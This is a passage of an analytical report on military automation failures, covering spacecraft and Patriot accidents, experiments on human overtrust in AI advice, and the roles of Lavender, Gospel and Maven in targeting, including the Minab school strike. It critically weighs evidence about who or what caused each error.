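Nancy Leveson, who studies software safety at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the search for a faulty part misses how these accidents happen. In *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, she examined five losses or near-losses and argued that most of the components had worked as specified, and that the trouble came from the way they worked together.

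The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs that detected contact with the ground so that the software could shut down the engines. Engineers knew that the sensors also produced a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements left this out. The lander was most likely lost because the software treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. If so, the sensors behaved as expected, the software met its requirements and the engines responded to a valid command.

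Leveson's theory, which McCarthy applied to the Patriot losses, treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, engineers and operators are each responsible for keeping part of the system within safe limits, and an accident means that this control was inadequate somewhere. Someone who classifies the accident as a coding error or a crew error may stop investigating before finding out why nobody caught the problem.

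The loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999 is a stronger argument against sorting failures by cause than the Mars lander, because the lander's incomplete requirement was a specification error. An engineer entered a wrong constant in a file for the rocket's upper stage, which made the software ignore the rocket's roll. The spacecraft's manufacturer had already decided that the filter using this constant was unnecessary, but left it in for consistency. Before launch, the software showed no rotation, although the rocket was turning with the Earth, and nobody was assigned to check. Engineers at the launch site had reported problems with the software, but nobody seemed to take them seriously. The programme office had also halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994.

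The wrong constant was an implementation defect, but correcting it would have left the organisation just as likely to miss the next defect.

Even if Leveson is right, someone still has to decide what to change in the weapon, and that decision depends on the kind of failure. Better management alone would not have corrected Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles. An engineer had to rewrite them. The spacecraft teams that Lutz and Mikulski studied likewise chose among correcting code, adding requirements, adding procedures and clarifying documents.

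However, a repair does not always reveal the cause. When a solar panel on one spacecraft was too damaged to deploy as planned, engineers added a software requirement to compensate. Anyone who inferred the cause from the repair would have blamed the software requirements for a hardware failure.

Sorting failures by cause helps engineers repair a particular weapon, while Leveson's approach helps the organisation find out why it missed the fault and what else it may be missing. Sorting them only into code, requirements and overtrust leaves out much of what interests Leveson, including management failures such as the vague warning before Dhahran and the poor handover on the Gettysburg.

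### How investigators affect the verdict

Investigators can identify causes only in the parts of a system they examine. Ding argues that military boards, whose members are typically operators, tend to avoid the design process because they do not want to implicate senior procurement officials. Fogarty's 153-page report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA, which designed the ship's displays. This is crude evidence, because any report would often mention the man who turned the firing key, and Fogarty did recommend changes to the displays. But he could not have explained why the displays did not show rate of climb without examining RCA. Leveson found the same gap in civilian investigations. Several of the spacecraft boards blamed the software without looking closely at how it had been developed, and she recommends putting more software experts on boards.

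The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls one result of this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over what the technology did. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers, but according to Ding, nobody responsible for developing the navigation software was held accountable.

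The idea is a good reason to check how much control an operator had, but it does not show that operators are blameless. The captain of the Gettysburg had the authority to hold fire. People outside the crew also have reasons to favour explanations that suit them. Raytheon emphasised causes beyond Patriot itself, and an engineer who lost an argument over a display has a reason to think the display mattered.

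Hindsight makes missing requirements look more obvious than they were. Prokop asks whether adding code could have prevented each incident, and acknowledges that this is much easier to answer afterwards. In 2007, F-22 fighters on their first deployment lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop doubts that anyone would have written a requirement about the date line beforehand, and suggests that a realistic test flight might have been a better way to find the problem.

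Evidence gathered before an accident is especially valuable because knowledge of the accident cannot have influenced it. GAO finished its interviews for a review of Aegis and other weapons in March 1988, months before the Vincennes fired. The auditors criticised the Navy's tests because crews could work out roughly when and from where the simulated attacks would come.

Secrecy probably distorts the record in favour of the equipment. The public often learns what a crew did, while the requirements and the code stay classified, so outsiders can identify the crew's mistakes more often than the software's. Counting only the cases with a clear cause will therefore overstate the share of failures for which operators were responsible.

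### Two losses in 2026

Early attributions can also be wrong about which weapon was involved. On the night of 1–2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation. A list of failures compiled that day might well have grouped them with the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

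Within days, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing three people familiar with initial reports, that the pilot of a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) could not confirm the story but called it plausible, because the visible damage to one jet and the survival of every crew suggested small air-to-air missiles. In December, Toropin was still attributing the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. The two accounts may not conflict, since a fighter defending Kuwait's airspace could count as part of its air defences. None of this shows that an automated weapon failed. If the Journal's sources are right, investigators will need to find out what the pilot saw and what controllers told the pilot before they can say whether a machine contributed.

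Even less is public about the F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, because the investigation into its "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft is still open. An unnamed US official told Toropin that American forces had fired on the jet. But Slayton (2026) writes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. Neither report identifies the weapon or explains why the other aircraft targeted the jet.

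## Experiments on whether people overtrust military AI

Accident reports rarely contain the repeated decisions needed to measure automation bias. Experimenters, however, can give hundreds of people the same choice, decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, and count how many follow it anyway. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without such evidence, that people will rubber-stamp a machine's targets.

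The few military experiments so far have produced conflicting results. Cadets and soldiers mostly resisted a machine's advice in some of them, but volunteers in another usually deferred to a robot that gave random advice.

### Judge, take advice, judge again

In the usual design, a person makes a judgement, receives advice from a machine or a human, and may then change the answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked people whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants had to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly hidden.

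A "team member" then gave an opinion. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and whether the advice was right. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

When the advice contradicts the first answer, there are four possible results:

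| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

Participants' first answers, given before they see any advice, let researchers distinguish people who erred because of the machine's advice from those who would have erred anyway. Including a human adviser helps show whether the problem is specific to automation. Someone who follows bad advice from people as often as from machines probably trusts advice too much in general.

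This design detects only errors of commission. Kahn and colleagues, who also used it, point out that their participants never had a chance to notice something the machine had missed. The design therefore cannot test for errors of omission like the one the crew of the Gettysburg made in the best-documented case of overtrust.

### Nine thousand adults

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. The researchers also scored each person's "AI background", a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores had a 20 percent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most.

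Horowitz and Kahn see differences in people's trust in AI as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, complete novices are wary of AI, beginners are impressed by it, and people who know it well understand its limits.

That is plausible, but switching is not always an error, since some people switch from a wrong answer to a right one. There were also probably few people at the high end of the curve, because the average background score was only 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for participants who had done badly when practicing are better evidence. As their AI background increased, the share of their switches that were correct rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

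It is also unclear how much switching would have been too much. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53 percent, which is barely better than tossing a coin. When two judges disagree about a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right. If the person is right with probability *p* and the adviser with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the adviser is right in this share of their disagreements:

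*q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

If a person who is right 53 percent of the time disagrees with an adviser who is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, the adviser has a 78 percent chance of being right. Someone who believed the adviser was that good should therefore have switched at every disagreement. Nobody had told the participants that the advice was right only about half the time, so by this standard many of them trusted the adviser too little, given what they knew.

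Participants took some account of their own ability. Those who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds. More people switched after advice from a fully tested human analyst than from a fully tested algorithm, but the reverse was true when both were still in training. People apparently expected an algorithm still in training to outperform an analyst at the same stage.

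### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both figures are low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the total. When the AI was wrong, the public followed its advice in an estimated 18.2 percent of rounds (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets in an estimated 8.3 percent (4.4 to 12.1). These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

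The cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times in total, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. Their estimated odds of doing so were about 60 percent lower than the public's, but a reduction of anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent would fit the data.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than bias. This result is much less reliable. The researchers describe counting only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about 44 percent of them with AI advice. That makes roughly 519 rounds, and the paper's total is 516, so the total must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as averse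 to algorithms. Even without this problem, the measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, as the researchers acknowledge.

The same problem makes automation bias look rarer than it was, because the AI could not switch people to a wrong answer they had already given. If first answers were right about as often as during practice (52 percent of the time for the public and 77 percent for the cadets), the public would have abandoned a right answer in about 35 percent of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and the cadets in about 11 percent. These are rough estimates, but the cadets still did much better than the public.

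The reason the cadets did better is hard to establish. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, but neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who made these errors. Practice scores didn't predict this either, so the cadets' greater skill at the task doesn't obviously explain the difference. Timing may have played a part, since the public took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot. Effort may have mattered too. The public's practice score was near 50 percent, with no time limit and nothing hidden, which suggests that many were guessing.

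Cadets switched more often when the adviser had finished its testing (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it had not (4.6 percent), while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. Neither group treated AI and human advice very differently. Cadets switched in 6.5 percent of rounds after AI advice and 6.1 percent after human advice, and the public in 12.1 and 11.1 percent. Most of the switching counted as automation bias therefore looks like a general willingness to take advice.

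### A robot that guessed

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference to AI in a simulated drone war. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight greyscale pictures of places, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had carried. After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

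| | 135 people in a laboratory | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance hardly mattered. In the laboratory, people were no more likely to defer to a life-sized humanoid than to a projection of one. Online, participants changed 65.1 percent of the answers that conflicted with a plain machine's text-box verdict, only slightly fewer than with a talkative humanoid.

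The participants' main mistake was overestimating the robot. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring would have been sensible if these ratings had been accurate. Participants also deferred selectively. Those who deferred had been about 50 percent confident in their first answers, compared with about 66 percent for those who did not.

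Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have realised the robot was faulty, because it admitted that it could be wrong and then disagreed with them half the time. But participants could not have reliably distinguished a random robot from a good one by counting disagreements, since they had only 12 rounds and never learned which answers were right. A robot that was right 80 percent of the time would have disagreed with a person who was right 72 percent of the time in about 37 percent of rounds, or four or five out of 12, compared with about six for the random robot.

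In other experiments, people get feedback on their decisions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes one in which participants sorted production-line items into faulty and sound with a machine's advice, and learned the correct answer after each decision. Studies of this type show that people trust accurate machines more than inaccurate ones. A crew that gets no such feedback may go on trusting an inaccurate machine for a long time.

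### Labels that made no difference

In 2024 Australian researchers found neither overtrust nor any benefit from good advice. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 officer cadets to act as gunners protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and could click a mouse to shoot the stranger who appeared in them. Some clips had boxes and labels that imitated image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels, whether right or wrong, made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

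In one series of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The statistical estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets chose correctly more than 90 percent of the time when it was a rifle, but only about 30 percent of the time when it was a camera. Accurate labels could have prevented many mistaken shots but apparently did not.

The researchers had told the cadets that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some cadets to ignore the labels. People may also prefer what they can see for themselves. With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is stronger evidence that the cadets didn't rely heavily on the labels than that the labels had no influence.

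### A replica of a real targeting aid

The largest military sample comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They reconstructed a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, 2025), an earlier outline of the project, describes the method as a survey with simulated decisions, in which the intelligence comes from either an AI or human analysts.

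Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers, especially when expected collateral damage was high. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky reports that the gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, but does not give the size of the effect. He also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

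This is good evidence that these personnel didn't trust machines more than people. It is weaker evidence that they didn't overtrust machines, because it compares their responses to two sources without checking whether their approvals were correct. If half of each source's proposed strikes were mistaken, and people approved 90 percent of the human analysts' proposals and 80 percent of the AI's, they would favour the humans but still approve far too many of the AI's strikes.

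The effect of the extra information is ambiguous for the same reason, since an explanation that persuades people to accept the machine's advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is good. According to the abstract, explanations made people evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. Hood (2023), in a study for the US National Intelligence University, similarly found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI's recommendations were easier to explain, although self-described experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

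Officers' stated views also suggest caution about AI. In Lushenko (2026), *AI, trust, and the war room*, senior US officers judged hypothetical AI systems whose features varied at random. They trusted systems more when the purpose was non-lethal, when a person kept some control and when international oversight applied. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral understanding, and none reported following it blindly. Such answers are weak evidence about behaviour, because people who defer to a machine seldom say they do so blindly.

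### Reliable machines and careless monitoring

People tend to monitor a machine less well when it is consistently accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied between high and low.

A likely reason for overtrust is that checking takes effort and almost never finds a problem. *The Development of Overtrust* describes an experiment with this trade-off. Participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a robot to feed their cat. They could call to check that the cat had eaten, but calling meant missing something more entertaining, such as a jungle trip. The robot worked several times and then failed. After several successful feedings, another call seems unnecessary, but a participant who skips it when the robot fails leaves the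 cat unfed.

An erratic machine is different because its users repeatedly see that it can fail. By Riggs's account, the Patriot crew held fire the day after the F/A-18 shootdown. That fits this pattern, but the crew had also just helped to kill a friendly pilot, which would make almost anyone more careful.

None of this makes an erratic machine safer overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that one machine gets one recommendation in ten wrong and its wary operator catches 80 percent of the errors. Out of 100,000 recommendations, 2,000 errors get through. A better machine is wrong once in 1,000, and its complacent operator catches only 20 percent of the errors, so 80 get through. The better machine is much safer, but nearly all of that safety comes from its accuracy. A designer who assumed that the complacent operator would also catch 80 percent would expect 20 errors to get through instead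 of 80.

It can be reasonable to check a reliable machine less often where errors are minor. In air defence, one missed error can destroy an aircraft, so checks may be worthwhile even if they find no errors for years.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments probably comes from how easily people could check the advice for themselves.

| Participants | Evidence they could use | Effect of the machine's advice |
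|---|---|---|
| 81 Australian cadets | A video of the scene | None detected |
| 236 West Point cadets | An aircraft picture and a guide, against the clock | Abandoned a right answer in roughly 11% of the cases where the AI contradicted it |
| 702 members of the public | The same picture and guide | The same, in roughly 35% of cases |
| 558 volunteers with a robot | Memory of a brief image | Changed 58 to 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |

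People defer more to the AI as their own evidence gets worse. Other differences could have contributed, such as the cadets' military training, which the volunteers lacked. But of the two groups who looked at the same aircraft pictures, the one that had more trouble reading them deferred more.

Patriot crews in 2003 were closer to the bottom of this table. They saw the Tornado and the F/A-18 only as symbols that the computer had already labelled as missiles, along with whatever flight data they had time to look up. But people can fail to use good evidence even when they have it. The Vincennes crew had reliable altitude data and still went wrong, without deferring to the machine.

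The safe choice also differs between tasks. An officer who refuses a strike with high collateral damage avoids killing civilians and usually faces no immediate danger, but a Patriot operator who refuses to fire at an incoming missile may die. Distrusting the machine is therefore much easier in the Israeli experiments than in air defence. In a related result, Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to change their minds about a target they had identified as civilian than about one they had identified as an enemy.

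The two studies also differed in what they compared and measured. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their volunteers might have deferred just as readily to a person. The Israeli study compared humans with machines, but it measured willingness to approve strikes, not how often people deferred to wrong advice. The strong deference to a robot in one experiment therefore doesn't contradict the preference for human analysts in the other.

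### Why investigators find more overtrust

Hawley and the Gettysburg investigators put much more blame on misplaced trust than the cadet experiments would suggest. One reason is that investigators start with failures. Even if crews rejected 95 percent of wrong recommendations, an accident board would mostly see the other 5 percent.

Laboratory experiments also leave out conditions that could make overtrust worse. The West Point cadets were volunteers, 236 of 529 invited, who earned a tiny amount of course credit for a survey that typically took 12 minutes. They were not tired from weeks of alerts, and nobody would die if they misidentified an aircraft. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful. Real danger might make people check more carefully, but fatigue and lack of time would make careful checking harder.

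The cadets also answered to no commander when they overruled an algorithm in the survey, whereas the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust their system. Kahn and colleagues recognise that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy warrants, and they would attribute the resulting errors to senior commanders rather than to operator bias. This largely reconciles the cadets' results with Hawley's findings, because people with no strong personal tendency to overtrust machines may still do so when their training and orders require it. It may also be relevant to disputed reports that officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve machine-generated targets.

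The most important difference between the experiments and real operations may be how often the machine is wrong. The AI in the aircraft experiments was wrong about half the time. Patriot's fatal errors in 2003 were far rarer. Its screens showed false missiles more often than that, but many batteries could have gone a long time without a serious error. Ten rounds with a system that is often wrong cannot reproduce the inattention that develops over months of using one that is nearly always right. The cadets' 8 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real crew would accept a wrong classification, and the true rate could be considerably higher.

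A more informative experiment would put trained crews in a simulator for ordinary shifts over several weeks, with their usual officers giving the orders. The researchers would insert one wrong classification among thousands of correct ones and record whether anyone checked the target's speed before firing.

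## Tests and wartime records of learned targeting systems

Armed forces use learned systems for targeting in two ways. Decision-support systems, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel and the American Maven Smart System, search intelligence and recommend targets to people, who decide whether to attack. Other learned systems are built into a weapon or vehicle and steer it towards an object they recognise in a camera image. Most public evidence about decision-support systems comes from anonymous officials who spoke to journalists, while evidence about the built-in systems consists largely of remarks about tests. No one has published an investigation of either kind of system as detailed as Fogarty's report on the Vincennes.

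### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in +972 Magazine, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as possible targets. According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred and judged about 90 percent correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

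If 10 percent of the 37,000 were mistakes, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The 20-second check would have caught few of them, because a civilian man would have passed it as easily as a militant.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) calls the reporting about brief reviews politically contested. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted. But they make this point in a footnote and rely on a single Washington Post article from 2024. That is not enough to dismiss the inside accounts of six officers, though these anonymous officers may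 know only how their own units worked.

Less is public about Gospel, which mainly proposes buildings as targets, and Abraham's sources gave no comparable error rate for it. Modern War Institute describes fast-growing target lists with coloured indicators of expected collateral damage. Even an accurate system of this kind can cause many wrong strikes because of its speed. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that finds 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. If both were wrong 5 percent of the time, the human process would produce five mistaken targets a year and the AI system more than 900.

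### What a confidence threshold decides

Someone must choose a minimum score before a system that scores people can produce a target list. In a hypothetical example, a system scores a million adults, 30,000 of whom are fighters.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters marked | 15,000 (50%) | 24,000 (80%) |
| Civilians marked | 485 (0.05%) | 4,850 (0.5%) |
| Share of the list that is wrong | 3% | 17% |

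Both columns use the same software, but the looser threshold adds 9,000 fighters and 4,365 civilians to the list. About a third of the newly marked people are therefore civilians, even though the whole list is 83 percent correct. An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply at another. This matters for Lavender because one of Abraham's sources said that the number of targets kept changing with how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. The 10 percent figure may have been right for the sample but too low later.

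How to classify a mistaken strike depends on which account is right:

| What happened | Classification |
|---|---|
| Commanders chose a threshold without knowing how many civilians it would let through | Specification error |
| Commanders knew the error rate and accepted it | Policy, outside the three kinds |
| Officers had the time and evidence to reject a wrong target but approved it | Operator overtrust |
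| Officers had only seconds, or orders to accept the list | Policy, outside the three kinds |

The second row is defensible even though a threshold is part of what the system is required to do. If commanders wanted a list on which one name in ten was wrong, the system met their needs, and the objection is to what they wanted. Engineers cannot resolve that legal and moral objection by rewriting a requirement.

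Abraham's sources said that Lavender's threshold could be moved and that officers reviewed its targets briefly. Kahn and colleagues dispute only the brief reviews, so the claim that people chose how much error to accept has better support than the claim that officers trusted the machine too much. Even if the reviews did last 20 seconds and officers had standing permission to skip the evidence, the overtrust code would not apply, because the officers would have lacked the time to reject a wrong target.

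Talbert describes a case missing from the table, in which the software discards all but one candidate before the officer sees any. An officer who picks the software's top recommendation from several candidates may be showing automation bias, but an officer who sees only one has nothing to compare it with. Talbert considers this a failure of institutions. In this report's terms, it would usually be a specification error, because somebody designed a process that withheld the information needed for a real choice.

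### Maven and the school at Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence in one program. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that its AI flags objects of interest in images, while human analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. Maven can also suggest and help rank targets, and it uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an Army corps with Maven and 20 people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war.

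Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of that war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian deaths in conflicts, lists at least 157 people killed, 123 of them children. A preliminary American assessment found that a US Tomahawk cruise missile was responsible.

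The school stood less than 100 yards from an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, according to Air Force Times. American databases still listed the site as military. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of Los Angeles Times reporting, an analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its listing.

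The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes a 2018 satellite image that already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, an image from about 2019 would also have shown a school, so the age of the imagery cannot be the whole explanation. In that case, somebody either did not look closely or did not recognise what was there.

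### Whether AI contributed

In early accounts in March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that human error had probably caused the mistake and that new technology was unlikely to have done so. Albergotti's sources agreed, saying that a fixed site like this one would have come from a list the military had compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helped to identify moving or unknown targets. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that the attack was a failure of basic targeting standards, under which an image is only a starting point. US forces had also made such mistakes before language models were used in targeting. Lawfare cites two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021.

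In September, Bloomberg reported a larger role for AI, citing officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan's summary of that investigation, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff used Maven to cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag Minab. The officials also blamed the old intelligence and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates these findings.

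EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the stronger claim that Maven recommended the site as a target. Even if Maven did, it may only have passed on the label in the database. None of these accounts presents evidence that an image-recognition model misclassified the school as a military building. The retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but knowing this would do little to distinguish between the accounts, because a person could have approved the strike under any of them.

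According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored them for "expediency". On this account, the failure was close to the opposite of overtrust, because people disregarded a correct warning from the software.

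Both accounts could be true. An alert that appears on every old record shows only that the record is old. With a thousand targets to prepare, staff may have dismissed such alerts as routine while still assuming that Maven would flag serious problems with a particular site. But the remedies differ, because staff who expected too much of Maven would have needed to know what it did not check, while staff who overrode its warnings would have needed more time or a commander who insisted on the checks.

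### Coding Minab

The record best supports a specification error in the databases as a contributory cause. The analyst's tool and the target database both apparently worked, but nobody had arranged for a correction in one to reach the other. This part of the failure involved no learned system. It would be an implementation defect instead if a contractor had failed to meet a written requirement to connect the two.

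It remains unclear whether staff trusted Maven too much in the Minab case. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff made an error of omission like the one on the Gettysburg. The school had its own website, so information about it was easy to find. However, the published accounts do not identify who relied on Maven for the Minab site or how long they had. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, but a reviewer with hundreds of sites may have had only minutes for each.

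Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be right. If nobody required Maven to look for obsolete intelligence, the software met its requirements, and whoever decided what Maven should do made a specification error by omitting that check. Palantir later added a function that re-reviews intelligence for factors that would disqualify a target. This is consistent with a missing requirement but does not prove one, because Palantir might have added the function whatever caused the accident.

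If CNN's sources are right, the decision to strike without verifying the site was a failure of command. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, formal vetting of the intelligence behind a target is optional under American doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab.

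Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An automatic comparison with public maps might well have caught this error, and it would also give staff more reason to expect the machine to catch future errors.

### How accurately learned systems recognise targets

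There are few figures on recognition, and most are old. The best-known comes from a US Air Force experiment that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to Air Force Times, the algorithm was right only about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence rating was 90 percent. A person who believed that rating would have expected ten errors in every 100 identifications, when there were actually about 75.

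Simpson blamed the training data. Engineers had trained the algorithm on a single missile seen at a slant, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. This is distribution shift, and specification error is the closest of the three codes because the examples that defined the task did not match the test conditions. The result is a reason to be wary of confidence scores, but it does not measure how current systems perform, because it came from one experimental algorithm and Simpson gave the accuracy as a rough figure in a talk.

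Maven's early results were uneven. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in snow. These numbers are dated, and they are hard to interpret without the number of images or the share of false alarms. A system that finds 60 percent of tanks and never mislabels a bus is much safer than one that finds 90 percent but often mistakes buses for tanks. The drop in snow is more informative than the average because it shows that software useful in one season could be nearly useless in another.

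Talbert gives a more recent example from a training exercise, playing on the enemy side. An AI system was watching a hotel's surveillance cameras for a member of the opposing team, who lowered their head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera a low priority and promoted other, higher-confidence matches. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the person by a slightly uneven walk. The software showed no obvious malfunction. This looks like a specification error, because lowering one's head is such an ordinary trick that a system unable to cope with it does not suit its purpose. However, a single anecdote does not show how often this happens.

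### Drones and drone boats

Ukraine provides the largest wartime trial of weapons that follow targets themselves. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot in the last part of the flight. With automatic terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen while the link still works, and software on the drone then tracks the target and steers towards it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that such autonomy raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent.

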